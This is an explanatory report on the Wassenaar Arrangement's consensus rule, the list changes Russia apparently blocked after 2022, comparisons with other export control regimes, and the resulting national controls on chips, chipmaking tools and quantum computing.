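# The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule and the turn to export controls outside it

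## What is the Wassenaar Arrangement and how does its list take effect?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep two common control lists, one of weapons and one of civilian technology with military uses. Each state agrees to require its exporters to get a licence before they ship a listed item abroad. The group began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members include the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus.

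The members, officially "participating states", change the lists by consensus, so a change passes only if no member objects. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, proposals on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and advanced chips have failed, and the United States and its allies have put matching controls into their own laws. Their experience is useful to anyone who wants an international body to keep technical definitions of AI up to date, since that body would also need a rule for changing its definitions.

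### Export controls, and why sellers coordinate them

Under an export control, a government publishes a list of items, and a company must get a licence before sending any of them abroad. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. According to a chapter by the Wassenaar Arrangement secretariat on the group's work, they may consider the destination and the security situation around it, how sensitive the item is, who the buyer is, and what the buyer intends to do with it.

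Dual-use items (goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses) are harder to control than weapons because most buyers want them for ordinary reasons. The dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, from special materials and electronics to marine and aerospace equipment.

One country's export control fails if another country sells the buyer the same goods. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers, in breach of the Western rules of the time. The US government held that Soviet submarines became much harder to detect as a result. US controls on American machines could not have prevented these sales. A company that loses an order to a foreign rival because of its own government's rules will also complain, with some justice.

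### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which started work in 1950 and aimed its restrictions at communist states. CoCom had no founding treaty, and its decisions required unanimity. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), it grew to 17 members, made up of every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

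CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, CoCom's 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed to close it and build a successor, provisionally called the "New Forum". CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its former members agreed to keep using the old lists at national level while three working groups negotiated the successor's rules, lists and administration.

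Russia joined the talks in September 1995, together with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The negotiators met that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and agreed to establish the arrangement. The opening plenary, in April 1996, broke off because the states could not reach consensus on every issue. It resumed in July, and 33 founding states adopted the "Initial Elements", the document that still governs the group. The new lists applied from 1 November 1996.

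The official history gives no reason for Russia's entry, but the diplomacy of 1993 suggests one. According to NTI, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed at their Vancouver summit that April to work on removing obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. CoCom was an obvious obstacle, and admitting Russia to its successor fitted that promise. Western governments also seem to have hoped that Russia, a large arms exporter, would behave better inside the group than outside it. The *Fact Sheet* (2023) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, credits Russian membership with some transparency about Russian exports. But in the Center's view, Russia's export decisions did not improve as expected, and Russia has at times obstructed list updates and treated the exchange of information as a chance to gather intelligence.

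Nine more states have joined since the founding, most recently India in 2017. China, Israel and Belarus, all of them significant exporters, remain outside.

### How a change gets onto the list

The participating states revise the lists once a year. Any of them can propose a new entry or a change to an existing one. The Experts Group, the subsidiary body for the lists, works on the wording during the year, while a separate General Working Group deals with policy. The experts' recommendations then go to the plenary, which includes all 42 states and normally meets in December. The chair rotates annually, and South Korea took over from Japan for 2026.

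Plenary decisions require consensus under section VII of the Initial Elements, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015): "All decisions in the framework of this Arrangement will be reached by consensus". The founders did not define consensus or provide for a vote if it fails. In 2004, the participating states amended an appendix by "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. This suggests that, in practice, consensus means the absence of objections. The consensus rule covers removals as well as additions, so an outdated entry stays in place until every state accepts its removal.

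The states completed their latest round of routine changes to the list in December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement does not list failed proposals. The states keep their deliberations confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, so outsiders usually learn who blocked a proposal only if a government or delegate discloses it.

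### What an entry looks like

The experts negotiate technical descriptions that an exporter should be able to apply from a data sheet, without knowing why the item matters to an army. For example, entry 3.A.1.a.5 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers analogue-to-digital converters, chips that turn a continuous signal such as a radar echo into numbers. The "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for physical goods; other letters stand for production equipment, materials, software and know-how. National lists use a slightly different form of the code, so 3.A.1 becomes 3A001 in American and European law.

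For these converters the entry has a threshold, the number that separates controlled items from uncontrolled ones, at each level of resolution:

| Resolution of the converter | Licence needed above this sample rate (million samples per second) |
|---|---|
| 8 bits to under 10 | 1,300 |
| 10 bits to under 12 | 600 |
| 12 bits to under 14 | 400 |
| 14 bits to under 16 | 250 |
| 16 bits or more | 65 |

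A converter with a resolution of n bits distinguishes 2ⁿ signal levels, so a 14-bit converter distinguishes 16,384. The control begins at a lower speed for converters with finer resolution. A 14-bit converter running at 300 million samples per second needs a licence under this entry, but a 12-bit converter at the same speed does not.

Notes beneath the entry specify how to measure a chip's performance. For example, exporters add up the speeds of a chip's channels only if the channels can interleave, meaning they take turns sampling the same signal. A 14-bit chip with four channels of 100 million samples per second each counts as 400 million if its channels can interleave, so it needs a licence. If they can only work separately, it counts as 100 million and needs no licence. Without such a note, two engineers could read the same data sheet and disagree about whether the chip needs a licence.

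A threshold can also be a formula. Entry 3.A.1.a.12 covers processors for the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of splitting a signal into its frequencies, if they process N data points in less than (N log₂ N)/20,480 milliseconds. For 1,024 points, the limit is half a millisecond.

Entry 3.A.1.a.9 consists only of the words "Neural network integrated circuits". It has no threshold or note, so an exporter of AI chips has to work out from those four words whether the entry applies. A fixed numerical threshold is clearer, but as ordinary commercial products get faster, it covers more and more harmless goods, and it may miss a new kind of device altogether. The participating states therefore committed in the Initial Elements to regular reviews.

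### What qualifies for the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's official criteria for dual-use items date from 1994, with amendments in 2005. An item has to be a major or key element in a country's ability to develop, produce, use or improve military capabilities of its own. The states should also consider:

- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
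- whether the experts can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another regime already controls it.

Foreign availability creates the same coordination problem for the group as a whole. If China, which is outside the group, makes an equivalent product and sells it freely, the members' 42 licensing systems will achieve little. Stricter criteria apply to two subsets of the dual-use list, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, and the states are expected to give each other more detailed reports on the items in them.

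The demand for a clear specification assumes that states can define the items they want to control. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, counts this among three assumptions on which all cooperation over technology exports depends. The other two are that states can control the movement of technology across borders and that they know whom the controls are meant to keep it from. CoCom's members knew whom their controls were aimed at. The Wassenaar states promised in the Initial Elements not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states, so they have to agree that an item is dangerous without agreeing on who should be kept from having it.

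"Another regime" usually means one of three older groups that have their own lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (founded in 1974, 48 participants) covers nuclear and nuclear-related materials, software and technology. The Australia Group (1985, 43 participants) covers items that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987, 35 participants) covers missiles and other unmanned aircraft able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The participant counts are from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, as of the end of 2022.

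### From the list to national law

Decisions made under the Wassenaar Arrangement in Vienna have no legal force of their own. The arrangement is not a treaty; its secretariat describes the decisions as "politically binding", and NTI points out that they have no formal enforcement mechanism. An entry on the control lists binds a company only once the company's government has written it into national law. Governments do this on their own timetables, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page advises readers to ask national authorities about dates.

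Many months can pass before changes to the Wassenaar list take effect. In the European Union, one annex to the dual-use regulation combines the lists of all four regimes, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 as a source for the 2025 changes. According to the *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, by the European Studies Unit, University of Liège, the European Commission adopted the new annex on 8 September 2025. It used a delegated act, which lets the Commission amend technical parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Both had two months to object. The annex was published on 14 November and took effect the next day, more than eleven months after the date on the Wassenaar list. The next round moved at about the same pace. The Brussels Times'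 *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported the Commission's update for the 2025 decisions on 14 September 2026.

Some states have also promised less than others. A footnote to the Initial Elements records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help them select goods for control. France was also named in the footnote until it asked to be removed in 2009. Countries outside the 42 participating states also consult the lists. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, called them a public good that any country may use and said the group holds regular discussions with 45 outside countries.

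### Who can veto what

No participating state can veto another's export. Under the Initial Elements, approving or refusing a sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one state's refusal does not bind the rest. If Germany refuses a licence for an item on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive List and Italy approves an essentially identical deal within three years, Italy only has to notify the other states within 60 days. For other items, it does not have to notify them. CoCom was stricter because its members could block one another's sales.

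Any participating state can, however, block a change to the list, because the arrangement makes such decisions by consensus. Even specialist reference pages get these veto powers wrong. NTI names the "absence of a veto" over list revisions as a difference from CoCom, but the consensus clause contradicts this, and the freedom NTI goes on to describe is each government's discretion in applying the list. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation correctly writes that Wassenaar states cannot veto proposed exports, but wrongly adds that CoCom was similar.

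Admission also requires consensus. An applicant should produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the main non-proliferation agreements and run effective export controls, and every existing participating state must then accept it. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a state, suspending it or removing its right to object. The other states could try to add one, but that would also require consensus, so the state concerned could block it. Russia can therefore keep its seat, and its power to stop changes to the list, for as long as it wants.

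## What has Russia blocked since 2022, and what was still agreed?

The participating states changed the control lists at every plenary from 2022 to 2025, so the deadlock was never complete. But they added far fewer items than in earlier years, and many proposals failed. The evidence that Russia was responsible is fairly good, though it comes mostly from European officials and not from the arrangement itself.

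### The last round before the invasion

The states agreed their last pre-war package in December 2021, two months before the invasion. The pandemic had prevented regular plenary meetings since 2019, so the package covered two years. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) lists several controls on new technology, including one on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel the current flows through. Chipmakers use the design in their most advanced products because it leaks less current at very small sizes.

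In August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, issued *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), which put four of the new controls into American law. Russia could have blocked any of the four but did not. *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, identifies them as the chip-design software, two semiconductor materials (gallium oxide and diamond) and pressure gain combustion, a technique for gas turbines.

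### What the states agreed from 2022 to 2025

The first plenary after the invasion met in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 2022. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the states adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and on rim-driven submarine motors, which turn the propeller from its outer edge. They also updated entries on high-performance computers, lasers, grenades and equipment for jamming satellite navigation.

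Most of the other changes that year were editorial. The *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2023* (2023), which explains the resulting changes to the EU's list, attributes about 150 lines to Wassenaar. Only about ten of them affect what needs a licence, and nearly all the rest are marked "Editorial change". Several of the substantive changes loosened controls. For example, the states raised the threshold for one class of laser from 50 to 80 watts, and the threshold for software and know-how used to make powerful computers from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second, adjusted for the type of processor).

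The chair also announced that the states had confirmed earlier controls on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools. Confirmation can matter because some entries have a "validity note" with an end date. Renewing them requires consensus, so one state could block renewal and make an entry lapse. The states added pressure gain combustion in 2021 with a three-year validity note, and the entry was still in the EU's list after the December 2024 round. Russia does not seem to have used the consensus rule to remove an existing control in this case.

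In November 2023 the states adopted new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). The change was small. According to the *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024* (2024), the states added oxygen to an existing entry on machines that grow thin crystal layers, which extended the entry to machines for gallium oxide. They had already listed gallium oxide itself in 2021. They also restructured the main encryption entry and raised several frequency limits for test instruments from 90 to 110 gigahertz, but changed nothing in the computer category.

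The December 2024 round was similar. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced new munitions-list controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and new controls on technologies for producing metal alloy powders for high-performance additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The powder control appears to add "ultrasonic atomisation", which uses ultrasound to break molten metal into powder, to a set of production processes in the dual-use list. The states also revised the specifications for oscilloscopes and laser diodes. The UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025), a notice to exporters, describes the munitions-list changes that Britain wrote into law in 2025 as "routine technical updates".

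In December 2025 the states revised several entries, including those for lasers common in the car and shipbuilding industries. The chairs of the three previous plenaries had each announced new controls, but the chair's statement for 2025 lists only updates, clarifications and removals. Some of the updates may still have widened an entry. The statement mentions ceramic composites, and The Brussels Times reported that the EU update of September 2026 added ceramic composites reinforced with mullite.

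The next plenary is due in December 2026, when the states plan to mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary. In late November, the newest list on its website was still the one from December 2025, and the arrangement had published no outcome by 5 December.

### How this compares with earlier years

The participating states changed the control lists more before the invasion. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) is six pages long, and its *Summary of Changes* (2018) is four. Much of the text in both is also editorial, so the table below instead counts the lines marked as new entries in the dual-use list. It excludes additions to explanatory notes and to the annex on explosives, and the counts from 2022 onward are based on the EU's change summaries.

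| Round | New entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Electro-optic modulators; read-out circuits |
| 2018 | 5 | Masks and reticles; platforms for launching spacecraft from the air |
| 2021 (covers two years) | 8 | Design software for gate-all-around chips; pressure gain combustion |
| 2022 | 2 | Supersonic flight technology; submarine motors |
| 2023 | 1 | Iodine pentafluoride |
| 2024 | 1 | Alloy powders made by ultrasonic atomisation |

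American implementing rules show a similar drop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) revised 50 entries in the US list, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *BIS Amends EAR CCL to Implement Changes Made to the WA List*. For the 2022 decisions, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated* lists only 14 revised entries.

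These counts are crude because they treat a single chemical and a whole class of machines as equal, and because one decision can alter several entries. The 2022 submarine motor control, for instance, required changes to the wording of neighbouring lines. The pandemic may explain part of the low figure for 2022, since the states had not met in plenary for three years, but it is a much weaker explanation for 2023 and 2024.

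An unchanged entry in the control list does not always indicate deadlock. The states raised the main performance threshold for computers from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops in 2017 and to 70 in 2021. They did not change it in 2022, 2023 or 2024, but they had also left it at 29 for four years before the war.

The EU's list contains a long series of entries that the Wassenaar states discussed but did not adopt, so the number of new Wassenaar entries is unlikely to have fallen simply because governments had less to propose.

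### The blocked items

In November 2025 the EU added a "500 series" to its control list, with entries numbered from 501, for items that the multilateral regimes have not adopted. The European Studies Unit at the University of Liège describes these as risks that "could not be unanimously agreed" in the regimes but that EU member states endorsed. In its memorandum to the update, the European Commission (2025) refers to commitments that EU states made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added to the control list" there.

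The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* has 23 new lines of this kind, 18 of them in the electronics category.

| Field | Lines | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 4 | Quantum computers; cryogenic cooling systems; parametric signal amplifiers; cryogenic equipment for probing wafers |
| Chipmaking tools | 7 | Equipment for lithography, dry etching, deposition and growing silicon layers; scanning electron microscopes; masks and pellicles for extreme ultraviolet lithography |
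| Chip technology and materials | 5 | Technology for gate-all-around transistors; software that extracts chip layouts; materials containing silicon or germanium |
| Chips and computers | 4 | Two groups of integrated circuits; computers containing one of those groups; assemblies with programmable logic chips |
| Metals and 3D printing | 3 | Additive manufacturing equipment; powders of refractory metals and high-entropy alloys; technology for coating systems |

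Many quantum computers work only near absolute zero, so they need the coolers. Parametric amplifiers strengthen the computers' very faint output signals. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on a chip, and a pellicle is a thin film that keeps dust off the mask carrying the pattern. Each entry has technical parameters that make it narrower than its short description in the table, so the EU did not control every silicon compound or electron microscope.

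Several of the blocked items are closely related to items the states adopted. Russia accepted a control on software for designing gate-all-around chips in 2021, but technology for producing the same transistors is in the 500 series. In 2024 the states agreed to control a process for making metal powders for 3D printing, but did not agree to control the printers. Wassenaar already had entries on lithography and on machines for growing crystal layers, and the failed proposals would have extended them. So the states agreed that chipmaking and 3D printing belong on the list, but disagreed about particular proposals.

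Neither the plenary chairs' statements nor the EU's change summary names the state that proposed any of the 23, so these documents give no basis for crediting the United States with the chip entries or a European state with some of the others.

The number of blocked items has probably grown since. The EU's next update, which AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026, included further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. According to The Brussels Times, the newly listed goods include equipment for developing and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, machines for cleaning single wafers and some advanced computing chips. The newspaper does not specify which goods Wassenaar adopted in 2025. But the plenary chair's statement for that year does not mention chips or chipmaking, so Wassenaar most likely did not adopt these controls.

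### The evidence that Russia blocked them

The arrangement's own publications do not show what Russia has blocked. The chairs' statements from 2022 to 2025 report no failed proposals, and they mention "areas of conflict" without naming the war in Ukraine. In August 2026 Molnár, the head of the secretariat, told a conference that the lists are "updated annually", which is accurate but leaves out the proposals that failed.

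The earliest official explanation comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 15.9.2023 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2023). In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that the regimes' changes in 2022 were "restricted in number" because of difficulties in their proceedings and in reaching agreement. It called these difficulties an "indirect consequence" of Russia's war of aggression. The Commission did not accuse Russia of a veto, and its wording would fit equally well if Western delegations had refused to do business with Russian ones. It was writing about the export control regimes in general, not only about Wassenaar.

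Officials were blunter in May 2024, after a meeting of EU ministers on export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcoming work on controls that states had agreed at multilateral level "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". Damien Levie, a Commission trade security official, wrote on LinkedIn of "controls blocked by Russia at the multilateral regimes". Dombrovskis's wording suggests that the other states had largely settled the content of the controls before Russia blocked them.

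Both officials were arguing for a change in EU law, which gave them a reason to stress Russia's role. But the governments they work with attend the Wassenaar meetings and know who objected, so other delegations could easily have recognised a false accusation. Their remarks are therefore good evidence that Russia blocked some proposals, though neither man said which ones.

A 2025 briefing by the European Parliament's research service describes the EU's additions as technologies that Russia had blocked, according to *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), an article in the export control trade journal WorldECR. The additions include quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits. The Parliament does not take part in Wassenaar negotiations, so its researchers presumably relied on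 governments or the Commission for this claim.

The rest has to be inferred from national control lists. The United States and several allies have adopted matching entries on the blocked items, and Britain uses the same 500-series numbering as the EU. Governments working independently would be unlikely to write the same technical definitions, so they probably worked from a shared draft, most likely from Wassenaar's Experts Group. But outsiders cannot determine from the matching entries who objected to the draft in Vienna.

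EU documents give some idea of how much support the proposals had. In a report on its use of delegated acts, the European Commission says EU states undertook, as members of the arrangement, to "control additional items uniformly". EU countries make up 26 of the 42 members, so if all 26 did so, the proposals had a majority even without counting the United States, Britain or Japan.

Russia therefore very likely objected to the main groups of blocked items. The evidence is weaker for each of the 23 individual lines, and another state may also have objected to some of them. A state with doubts about a proposal would have had little reason to voice them if it expected Russia to block the proposal anyway.

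### Russia's aims in the arrangement

Russia's reasons are harder to establish than its objections. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports on a November 2024 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the analysis, Russia regards the arrangement as a way to maintain its international status, wants to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", and wants to be able to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests". WorldECR presents both phrases as quotations within the analysis but does not identify whose words they are. This secondhand account from an American think tank is weaker evidence than a statement from the Russian foreign ministry would be.

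The second aim has some basis in the founding promise not to direct the arrangement against any state. A Russian diplomat could argue that new controls on chipmaking tools break the spirit of that promise, because Western governments would use them to refuse sales to Russia. Those governments could answer that the controls apply to sales to every other country too, and that each state decides for itself whom to refuse.

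Russia probably blocks new entries more because of its interests as a buyer than as a seller. Since Russia treats the dual-use list only as a "reference list", a new entry would place little burden on its exporters. But it would lead other members to require licences for goods that Russia may want to import. The United States and the EU already restrict such sales through sanctions and national controls, so a new entry would matter more in countries such as India and Türkiye, which belong to the arrangement but have not joined the Western sanctions.

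This explanation fits the record reasonably well for advanced chips and the tools to make them, which Russia struggles to produce at home. It fits less well for other goods, because Russia did not block controls on machines for gallium oxide in 2023 or on metal powders in 2024, although both could be useful to its own arms industry.

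## Is the consensus rule the cause of the deadlock?

The usual explanation of the deadlock is that every participating state has to agree to a change and Russia has refused since 2022. *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies*, a trade-law article on Mondaq, gives this explanation and adds that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions to the control list". That overstates the record, since the states added four dual-use entries between 2022 and 2024.

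The consensus rule cannot explain the deadlock by itself. The member states have used it since 1996, with Russia as a member throughout, and they adopted eight new dual-use entries under it as late as December 2021. Russia's hostility is the obvious candidate for what changed in 2022, but the process was already slow, and the allies had not agreed among themselves on advanced chips.

### The three sister regimes

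The Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also decide by consensus. Russia belongs to the MTCR and the NSG but not to the Australia Group. The NSG works much as Wassenaar does. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, technical experts draft the control list entries and the plenary adopts changes by consensus.

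| Regime | List changes in 2022 and 2023 | Later list changes | Agreed public texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group (without Russia) | New entries for four marine toxins and one precursor chemical; deletion of cholera toxin | Incremental updates in 2024 and 2025; further updates in June 2026 | A statement after every plenary, issued by the chair |
| MTCR (with Russia) | Editorial changes and clarifications in 2022; limited updates in 2023 | Incremental updates in 2024 and 2025 | No plenary statement in 2022 or 2023; an anniversary message in 2022 |
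| NSG (with Russia) | Two small technical changes in 2022; new controls on heavy-water production in 2023 | Incremental updates in 2024; a revised dual-use list in July 2025 | No plenary statement in 2022 or 2023; revised background documents in 2022 and 2026 |

The entries for 2022 are based on Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, and those for 2023 on its successor of the same title, by Brockmann and Héau. For 2024, the summary of SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the regimes as a group made incremental updates, but gives no details for each regime. SIPRI's summary for 2025 does the same, but adds that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the Wassenaar list.

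All three regimes therefore kept changing their lists, whether or not Russia was a member. In 2023 the NSG added controls on processes for making heavy water, although Russia could have blocked them. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and can give a country a route to plutonium.

Russia's membership had a clearer effect on political decisions. Russia held the MTCR chair when it invaded Ukraine, and most other members stopped working with the chair, though their technical experts kept meeting. Brockmann and Héau found that Russia prevented agreement on plenary statements and future chairs, and would accept very few states as chair. Brazil ended up chairing the MTCR and the NSG during overlapping periods. As of December 2025, the latest plenary statement on the MTCR news page was from Sochi in October 2021.

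Even so, the members could still agree on some texts. They adopted a message for the MTCR's 35th anniversary, according to the plenary report by the MTCR (2022). The NSG's members decided to update the group's background document, and in April 2026 its chair sent the new version to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reprinted it in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Members evidently found it easier to agree on texts about the regimes themselves than on texts about current events. The Australia Group does not have this difficulty, and its latest plenary statement (Australia Group, 2026) called on Russia by name to comply with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

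Wassenaar's annual statements are not evidence of whether its members agree, because the chair issues them and, as Brockmann notes for 2022, they do not need consensus.

### What the comparison can show

The records of two other regimes suggest that neither a consensus rule nor a hostile member is enough on its own to cause deadlock. The Australia Group works by consensus, and Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, judges it the regime with "the most consistent ability to find consensus" on list changes. The NSG has continued some technical work despite having a hostile member.

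Three regimes are a very small sample, however, and they differ in more than Russia's membership. The Australia Group's members are already bound by treaties that prohibit chemical and biological weapons. Russia is a large nuclear exporter with nuclear weapons, and it presumably wants to keep other countries from acquiring them. Chips and quantum computers have large civilian markets, no treaty bans them, and Russia wants to import the chips. The Australia Group also has a different procedure, in which officials settle most list changes in a subsidiary meeting, usually without needing the plenary's approval.

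Nobody has asked the Australia Group to control anything as commercially important as an advanced chip, so we can't tell from its record whether 42 like-minded countries and the EU could agree to control one. Brockmann's study of the group gives some reason to doubt it. The group has had no major reform in ten years, although some analysts expected it to produce results more often because its members think alike. Outside observers also fault it for being slow on emerging technology.

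Counting adopted changes is also a poor way to detect a deadlock. In 2022 and 2023, the Australia Group added five substances to its lists and Wassenaar added three dual-use entries, which is not a dramatic difference. Wassenaar stands out for its long series of failed proposals. SIPRI writes in its 2026 backgrounder that Russia has used its position to veto new items in all three regimes it belongs to, but SIPRI's examples of failed proposals are all from Wassenaar.

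Comparing Wassenaar before and after the invasion avoids most of these problems, because the rule, the members and the general subject stayed the same. New entries fell sharply. But the proposals may also have become harder to agree on, because the United States began pressing for controls on chips and quantum technology at about the same time.

### How slow the arrangement was before the war

Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list could take up to three years even in normal times, according to CSIS. The workload is part of the reason. In 2022 the states submitted 105 proposals, and the experts had to consider each one within an annual cycle.

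Some of the blocked items were still under discussion when the war began. Brockmann, drawing on an October 2022 presentation by the Wassenaar secretariat, listed proposals on quantum technologies, 3D printing, the interception of communications and the jamming of drones. He expected them to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation".

His later study of the Australia Group explains why this kind of work is slow in any regime. A control list entry needs technical parameters, and in a young field the parameters that matter are still changing. Governments may want to support research first, or fear losing business to countries outside the regime. They may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A majority vote would override an unconvinced government, but experts would still have to work out which parameters to use.

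Controls on established technologies can also be slow to change. The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains that a review in 2010–2013 raised the maximum diameter in its entry on gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from 400 to 650 millimetres. The group did not update its separate entry on composite tubes, which can serve as centrifuge rotors, to match until 2023. A political dispute seems unlikely to explain the ten-year delay, since the update only made the two entries consistent.

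Governments then add delays of their own, without any foreign veto. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations for Missile Technology Items* (2023) put into American law some MTCR changes that the members had agreed to more than five years earlier, in March 2018.

The best-known dispute in Wassenaar before the war concerned "intrusion software", programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or take control of the machine. In December 2013 the states agreed to control the systems used to create, deliver and operate such programs, but not the programs themselves. Their main reason was that companies were selling these systems to repressive governments. But security researchers use similar tools to test networks, and they often send details of newly found flaws to colleagues abroad. Many feared they would now need a licence to do so.

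The problem became obvious when BIS published a draft US rule in 2015. Researchers and technology companies objected so strongly that BIS did not adopt it, and the US government went back to Vienna to renegotiate an entry it had accepted. In December 2017 the states exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. BIS issued its own version of the control in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

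Russia blocked neither the entry nor its correction. The states reached consensus on a badly drafted text, and the affected researchers' objections had an effect only afterwards. The consensus rule made the mistake harder to fix, because changing the entry required every state's agreement. The known fault stayed in the list for four years, which is a long time for controls on software.

The MTCR had a longer dispute that frustrated the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Washington has submitted a series of proposals since 2017 to relax the export guidelines for certain drones. Its repeated proposals suggest that its partners were not persuaded. In 2020 the US government announced that it would reinterpret the guidelines for slower drones on its own. So governments were already bypassing consensus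 before the invasion of Ukraine, in this case to loosen a control.

Slowness explains the failures of 2022 well and those of 2023 fairly well, but the explanation gets weaker each year. If a proposal takes three years and was already under discussion in October 2022, it should have been ready by the end of 2025. By then several governments had put matching entries into their own laws, which they could hardly have done if the experts had still been arguing over the wording.

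### Advanced chips and the allies

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Its allies had not yet agreed to do the same, which is enough to explain why these controls were not on the Wassenaar list at that point, even without a Russian veto.

Washington probably did not propose the October 2022 chip controls in Vienna before adopting them. Proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot be certain, but neither Brockmann's survey of 2022 nor Brockmann and Héau's survey of 2023 mentions a US proposal on advanced chips, although both discuss other proposals on emerging technology. The arrangement could not have adopted the American policy as it stood anyway, because Wassenaar entries do not single out countries. At most, Washington could have proposed the technical thresholds and left each government to decide whether to sell to China.

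The Netherlands, which makes some of the most important chipmaking tools, followed in March 2023 by announcing national controls on them. According to Brockmann and Héau, it also indicated that it would propose controls in Wassenaar, but the responsible minister thought consensus unlikely and said Russia might block the proposal. The Dutch government therefore planned its own controls without waiting for Russia to object. A veto can affect policy this way before anyone uses it, which makes its effects hard to count.

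The allies' controls became more similar over the next two years. Britain introduced a national control on chips in April 2024, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The unit's earlier notice, *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), describes the controlled chips as high-end processors "most suitable for AI training". The EU followed in November 2025. These governments may still disagree about which sales to China to refuse, but that does not prevent them from listing the same chip.

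### How much each explanation accounts for

The causes differ between the groups of blocked items, and their weight changes over time. The table gives a rough judgment for each group.

| Blocked items | Russian objection | Slow drafting | Disagreement among allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Main cause from 2023 | Main cause in 2022 | Little sign of it |
| Chipmaking tools | Main cause after early 2023 | Minor | Main cause until early 2023 |
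| Advanced chips and computers | Probably the main cause from 2024 | Some effect | Main cause in 2022 and 2023 |
| Chip technology and materials | Probably the main cause | Unclear | Little sign of it |
| Metals and 3D printing | Probably the main cause by 2025 | Large at first | Little sign of it |

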